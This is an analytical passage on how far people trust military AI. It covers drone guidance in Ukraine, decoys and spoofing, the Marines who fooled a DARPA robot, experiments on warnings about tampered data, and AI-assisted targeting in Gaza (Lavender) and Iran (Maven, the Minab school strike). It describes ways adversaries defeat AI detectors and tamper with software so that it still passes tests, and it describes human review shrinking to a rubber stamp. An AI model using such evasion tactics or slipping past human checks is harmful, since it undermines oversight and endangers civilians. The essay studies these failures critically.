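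Pixel lock follows whatever the pilot has marked, so it does not protect his own side if he marks a friendly target by mistake. Software that recognises types of vehicle may not help much, because both armies use cars, motorcycles and Soviet-designed tanks. The main safeguard is the pilot's judgement when he locks on, and under jamming nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

The risk also depends on where the drone is flying. Twenty kilometres behind Russian lines, it is unlikely to meet Ukrainian troops, although civilians may be using the same roads. In the contested strip between the armies, a soldier crossing a field could belong to either side. A clean record on long-range strikes is therefore weak evidence that a drone is safe close to friendly infantry. It will encounter friendly troops more often there, and they are easier to mistake for enemy infantry than for a supply convoy.

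### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Pilots can tell when a drone is being jammed, but they may not notice spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals. The drone then calculates the wrong position while its instruments may look normal. Some Ukrainian long-range drones therefore also navigate by sight. Their software compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, according to a ministry account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). False radio signals do not affect this comparison, but snow or heavy shelling may make the ground look different from the stored images.

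Decoys and camouflage, which CSIS also considers in its study of the war, affect the choice of target instead. Suppose an army surrounds each real vehicle with three decoys, and neither the pilot nor the software can tell them apart. A drone that hits 80% of the objects it attacks will then hit a real vehicle in only 20% of its attacks. Its recorded hit rate could stay at 80%, because it still goes where the pilot sends it. Even if the pilot is right to trust the guidance, he could greatly overestimate how many real vehicles he has destroyed.

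In a simpler example, which Paul Scharre recounts in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, US Marines fooled a DARPA robot with software meant to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of the robot for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him (Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*).

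Scharre attributes the failure to distributional shift, meaning that the system encountered data unlike its training data. It had learned to recognize walking people and little else. He told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do even in 2023, and a present-day system trained on far more images might well notice a moving box. But he considers brittleness especially serious for armies because their opponents keep adapting.

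A test score is an average over the conditions the testers included, but an enemy can change how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector spots 95% of people who walk towards it and 5% of those who somersault. If 99 out of every 100 people in the test walk, it will detect about 94% of people overall. An enemy who discovers the weakness will send only soldiers who somersault, and the detector will then catch 5% of them. Repeating the original test would still give a score of about 94%, because the detector itself has not changed.

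Engineers can add somersaults to the training data, but the enemy will then look for another way to fool the system. In June 2025, neither side's machine-vision drones could adapt to new conditions without human help, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). If the enemy repaints its trucks, for example, a pilot's experience with a drone can become outdated even though the drone hasn't changed.

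### Warning people about false data

An army could warn its operators that the enemy may have tampered with their data. Biros, George and Zmud (2008), in *Inside the Fence*, tested such warnings in a field experiment with professionals who relied on computer data to make decisions. A warning helped them notice manipulated data, but traditional classroom training did not. Combining a warning with training just before the task helped more, but also led to more false alarms, in which people rejected sound data. The best detectors found only 25% of the manipulated data.

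Suspicion and workload also change how much people rely on a machine. Biros, Daly and Gunsch reported in 2004 that people with more to do relied more on automation. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a US Air Force thesis that Biros and Gunsch supervised, describes an experiment on the same question. Forty graduate students and cadets directed simulated fighters from a radar plane defending Malta. Software recommended which aircraft to send where. Participants could accept its advice with one click or direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three clicks.

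Before the mission, half of the participants read that an enemy had attacked the software and that its recommendations were now about 15% less reliable. The warning was false and Daly did not alter any data, so the experiment shows how suspicion affected reliance but not whether people could detect tampering. He also gave half of each group about 2.5 times as many aircraft to handle as the other half.

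| Group | Trust after the mission (scale of 1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, light workload | 4.72 | 82% |
| No warning, heavy workload | 4.90 | 84% |
| Warning, light workload | 3.54 | 42% |
| Warning, heavy workload | 3.38 | 62% |

The two groups that received the warning had similarly low trust in the software, but the busier group accepted 62% of its advice, compared with 42% for the other. The extra work seems to have made people follow the software more without making them trust it more, which fits Lee and See's distinction between reliance and trust.

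The group with time to spare rejected more than half the advice of a system that was working normally. One participant accepted none of it, and the other nine accepted about 46% on average. This may not have been an overreaction, since they might have directed the aircraft just as well themselves. Daly analysed how often people accepted the advice but not how well they defended the island. Each group had only ten people, none of whom had done the job before.

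*In Automation We Trust* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) found instead that trust in automation fell as workload rose, and that trust in a human source rose with risk. Its participants had to choose between a machine's suggestion and a person's, while Daly's had no human adviser. A busy operator may rely on a colleague if one is available, and otherwise on the machine. Pearson and colleagues also reported on trust, which in Daly's experiment did not reliably predict what the busiest participants did.

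### Distrust as the enemy's aim

Daly saw that an attacker could exploit both effects. Operators who believe their system has been attacked may trust it less and take longer to decide, even if nobody has touched it. If an attacker really has corrupted it, overloading the operators may keep them following its bad advice. An enemy could therefore spread rumours of an attack when a crew has time to doubt its system, and tamper with the system when the crew is too busy to check it.

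In the earlier drone figures, the skilled pilot under heavy jamming hit the target in 40 of 100 attacks by hand and in 70 with guidance. If a rumour of tampering persuades him to switch the guidance off, the enemy could lose about 30 fewer targets in every 100 attacks.

The operator should often keep using the guidance even if the rumour is partly true. If tampering only makes drones miss, guidance remains the better choice until about 43% of them are affected, because the other 57% would still produce 40 hits, as many as he would get without it. But if each affected drone strikes his own side, and he considers that as bad as losing nine hits, he should switch the guidance off once tampering affects about 3% of the drones. An enemy therefore needs far less evidence to persuade operators to abandon guidance if they fear strikes on their own side than if they only expect misses.

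It is unclear whether either army in Ukraine has tried this on drone pilots. A false rumour of faulty guidance would probably be hard to sustain in a unit that flies every day, because pilots can test the guidance on a harmless object and watch the result from another drone. If they found a fault, they would still need to know whether other drones shared it. A Patriot crew cannot fire missiles every day to check its system, so it has to rely on simulated tests, and an enemy who has tampered with the software may have made sure that it still passes them.

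## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

A drone pilot in Ukraine can often decide when to hand control to the software. Officers who approve targets for air strikes have less choice, because their superiors decide how many targets to ask for and how much checking to allow. Israeli intelligence officers told a journalist in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds checking each man an AI system marked as a militant in Gaza. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US forces hit a school in the city of Minab. Their records still listed the school as part of a naval base. Whether AI helped to select it as a target remains disputed.

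The software in both wars is decision support. It proposes or ranks targets and a person decides whether to attack, so a human is formally in the loop. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) compared such systems with autonomous weapons and found that both affect people's role in targeting decisions.

### Lavender and Gospel

Most of what the public knows about the Israeli systems comes from Yuval Abraham's reporting for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. In 2023 he described Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to bomb. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine found 100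 a day.

Lavender marks people, rather than buildings, as targets. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relies on accounts from six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They said the program had learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their contacts and how often they changed phones. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man came home, often to his family.

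About two weeks into the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90% were right. It then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and checked dozens a day. He felt he contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The people Lavender wrongly marked included police officers, militants' relatives, men with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

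### What the 10% error rate leaves out

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender marked 3,700 people who were not militants. The remaining 90% is the chance that a flagged person is a genuine target, unlike the 99% figure for the radar classifier described earlier. But it is an average over the whole list, and one source told Abraham that the list grew or shrank depending on where the army set the threshold. Suppose 95% of the 20,000 highest-scoring names were right and 84% of the other 17,000 were. The average would still be about 90%, but an officer looking at a name from the lower group would face a 16% chance of error.

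A check that only confirms the target's sex hardly changes these odds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and ten of those 100 are women. Removing the women leaves 900 militants among 990 people, so the share of militants rises from 90% to 91%.

The 90% figure also covers only the intended target, so even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have protected his family or neighbours. According to Abraham's sources, the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant, and it sometimes bombed a house after the target had left.

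### The denial, and what others found

The Israeli military rejected this account in a 2024 statement to *The Guardian*, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

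These accounts conflict over what Lavender does. They conflict less over how officers checked targets, because a directive can require an independent examination and officers can still complete it in 20 seconds. Records of how long each approval took and how many names officers rejected would help settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

Later reporting supports the claim that commanders loosened the rules. In December 2024, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials found that Israel had severely weakened its safeguards for civilians, adopted flawed ways of finding targets, and routinely failed to review the harm after strikes. An order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had acted lawfully. Israel could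 have issued the order without any AI, but officers could hardly have found so many junior militants to strike without some automated way of identifying them.

### What a signature is worth

Several officers described constant pressure from superiors for more targets. One officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at half an hour each. If an army wants the whole list reviewed quickly and has few analysts, they will do the shorter check even if its directives require a longer one.

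But a shortage of time may not be the whole explanation. An officer who approved 60 names a day at 20 seconds each spent only 20 minutes on them. He no doubt had other work, but he could probably have spent longer on some names if anyone had wanted him to. His superiors had already decided that the machine was accurate enough, so rejecting many names would have meant questioning their decision as well as delaying the strikes.

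His signature is therefore poor evidence that he trusted Lavender. Some officers apparently did trust it. One told *The Guardian*, with which +972 had shared its findings, that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer might have doubted half the names and signed anyway. In Lee and See's terms, both would have relied on the machine, but only the first out of trust. The US Army had also told its Patriot crews to trust their system without question, so their reliance did not show what they believed either.

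Approval without a real check can mislead the next person in the chain. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 80 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones, so 98% of the 875 targets he approves are right. If a reviewer approves everything, only 90% are right. A commander sees the same signature on both sets of files and may assume in both cases that somebody found the evidence convincing.

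The commander could tell the two reviewers apart by their rejection rates, which are 12.5% for the first and zero for the second. He could also slip in old files on known civilians and count how many the reviewers approve. If they approve most of them, he should treat the human check as if it did not exist.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who were spending up to 16 hours a day watching drone video. Its first software picked out objects of interest in the footage. The current Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identifies the unit best placed to hit a target and proposes a direction of attack and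 a munition.

Maven can suggest targets and help rank them, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to scan and summarise documents. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

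US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, reportedly ten times what they could have managed before Maven, according to Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*. That is one target every 86 seconds. By May the total was over 13,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling these strikes and cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Later in the statement he made a less dramatic claim, that the time it takes to coordinate targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours.

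Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, promised that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. The rate was one target every 86 seconds, so that promise is hard to assess without knowing when humans checked the targets. Planners had selected many of them long before the war, apparently including the Minab school, so reviewers could have examined these over several years.

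### What is known about the Minab strike

The missile strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school at about 10:45 a.m. Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths. The mission also found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. President Trump said a week later that Iran had carried out the strike.

The best-supported findings are that the United States hit the school and that it used outdated information. *The New York Times* reported on 11 March that a military investigation had provisionally reached both conclusions. Satellite images, verified videos and the military's own early damage assessments also pointed to US responsibility. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, but later satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Human Rights Watch argued in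 *Iran* (2026) that using the old data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require.

According to press reports based on anonymous sources, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the database planners used to choose targets. Others reportedly reviewed the site several times in later years and never corrected the database. A letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites these reports, so it adds no independent confirmation. A second letter, from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), complains that the school was on a list of "verified targets".

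The most serious allegation is that senior commanders approved strikes after bypassing warnings in databases that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Several sources told CNN this, and two of them said the commanders did it for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*). If this is true, the human check failed because commanders overrode a warning, which automation bias doesn't explain well.

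Accounts conflict on what role AI played. Officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, and said the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation.

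Both accounts could be right. People may have put the school on the list years earlier, and Maven may then have ranked it and matched it to a missile. In that case, the software would have passed on a human error. It might still have contributed to the mistake if a reviewer treated its recommendation as independent confirmation. A recommendation drawn from an outdated database does not confirm that the database is correct, just as the Tornado's missing IFF reply did not confirm a Patriot label that already took the missing reply into account.

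### The arithmetic of an ignored warning

A warning that appears on hundreds of targets is easy to dismiss. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, 600 carry a warning that their information is out of date, and ten of those 600 have become civilian buildings. The chance that any one of the 600 is still a military target is 590 in 600, or 98%. A commander may feel safe approving each one individually, but if he approves them all, his forces will bomb ten civilian buildings.

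Checking all 600 at two hours each would take 1,200 hours, or one working day for 150 analysts. Under the firing rule described earlier, the commander should strike without checking only if hitting a civilian building is less than 59 times as bad as delaying the strike. A day's delay usually does little harm when the target is a building, because buildings cannot move. A Patriot crew had only seconds to decide, so it could not delay to check. Delay can do more harm at the start of a war, when surprise matters and ships or launchers may leave, but that is a reason to strike a few urgent targets immediately and check the rest.

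Haste on the day can explain why commanders did not catch the mistake at the last opportunity, but not why nobody corrected the record between 2019 and 2026. Slowing down the campaign would have helped only with the first of these failures, and only if someone had used the extra time to look at new satellite pictures.

### Whether AI gives reviewers better information

Supporters of these systems can point out that people made terrible mistakes without them. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In both, the operators read ambiguous information as confirming what they already believed.

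Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the Minab error. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel and flag a new wall. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want an automated check of every target against public services such as Google Maps. This would give reviewers the evidence they need from outside the military's database. It could also have found the 2019 note if someone had connected the two systems.

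This is a good argument for using AI to look for reasons not to strike, but a weaker one for using it to propose targets. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather (Air Force Times). The system may have improved since, and software that finds objects people don't have time to look for can be useful even if it makes more mistakes. But when the Pentagon collected those figures, a reviewer would have been wrong to assume that Maven identified objects better than he did.

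Comparing the machine with a person may also be the wrong test. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects that people and software produce the outcome together, and that faster software changes how people check. Suppose an air force used to hit 100 targets a day with 10% of them wrong, and AI lets it hit 1,000 a day with 5% wrong. Each strike is half as likely to be a mistake, but daily mistakes rise from 10 to 50. If the air force would eventually have hit the same 1,000 targets without AI, the faster campaign makes fewer mistakes in total, 50 instead of 100. But it leaves less time to notice the first mistake and correct the target list before the next strike.

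Better information helps only if someone acts on it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarised CNN's reporting, commanders had received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. A commander willing to bypass those warnings might also have bypassed an alert from Google Maps.

Crootof therefore blames the Pentagon's decision process. The department hired about 166 people under President Biden to reduce civilian harm, then eliminated their positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Those staff might have insisted on rechecking the old targets. However, the database error probably went uncorrected during the years they worked there, so it is uncertain whether keeping them would have saved the school.

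### The hearing in September

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Congress, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, and that targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five witnesses came from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing did not test their arguments.

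The warning fits the reports from Gaza better than those from Minab, where reviewers had had seven years to correct one entry. The Minab case also makes one proposal for protecting human judgement look weaker. A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The outdated database at Minab might have counted as such a source. To prevent a repeat, the second source would have to be both recent and independent of the first.

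The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a person to have at least five seconds to intervene before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for urgent defence. It fears that without a few seconds to think, an operator becomes a rubber stamp. The Israeli officers had about 20 seconds, but at least one said he had still become a stamp. Five seconds might be enough for an operator to stop an obvious malfunction, but not to find out who lives in a house.

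### Trust after the errors became public

No one seems to have published measurements of how much users trusted Lavender or Maven before and after the systems' errors became public. The available evidence concerns how the systems were used. Abraham's sources said in 2024 that the Israeli army had stopped marking junior militants en masse as targets for strikes on their homes, partly because of American pressure. By then, most homes in Gaza had also been damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had been displaced, so data linking a man to an address had become less useful. These factors could explain the change without any loss of trust in Lavender.

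In the 2026 study *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel were reluctant to follow a replica of a targeting system. The study does not establish whether their confidence had fallen, because its experiments did not measure the same people's attitudes before the Gaza war. They could already have been reluctant before Lavender became notorious.

In the United States, use of Maven grew after Minab. Stanley told Congress in May that the number of users had quadrupled and that more than 50,000 people had access. He wanted to extend AI-enabled warfighting to over three million. "The question now is not whether it works", he said. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth had told senators about two weeks earlier that AI was at the forefront of the department's plans, including for targeting. These statements are good evidence of what the leadership wanted, but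 they do not show how much users trusted Maven, since an analyst who logs on because his command has adopted it may privately trust it less than he did in February.

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire. Officials could attribute Minab to a database error and conclude that Maven had worked, and they may have been right. The victims at Minab were also foreign civilians, like those on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, so no American unit had to fear that it would be hit next.

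Officers also cannot learn anything about AI from a strike unless they know whether AI was used in it. In February 2024, a US Central Command official said that Project Maven had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, the Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian. But when pressed, the department said it could not determine whether the strikes had used AI (Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*).

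After the school strike in Minab, Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, Cohen's sources said. The Pentagon had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Meanwhile, American commanders kept choosing targets in Iran, and most could not read what the people involved in the school strike had said about how it happened.
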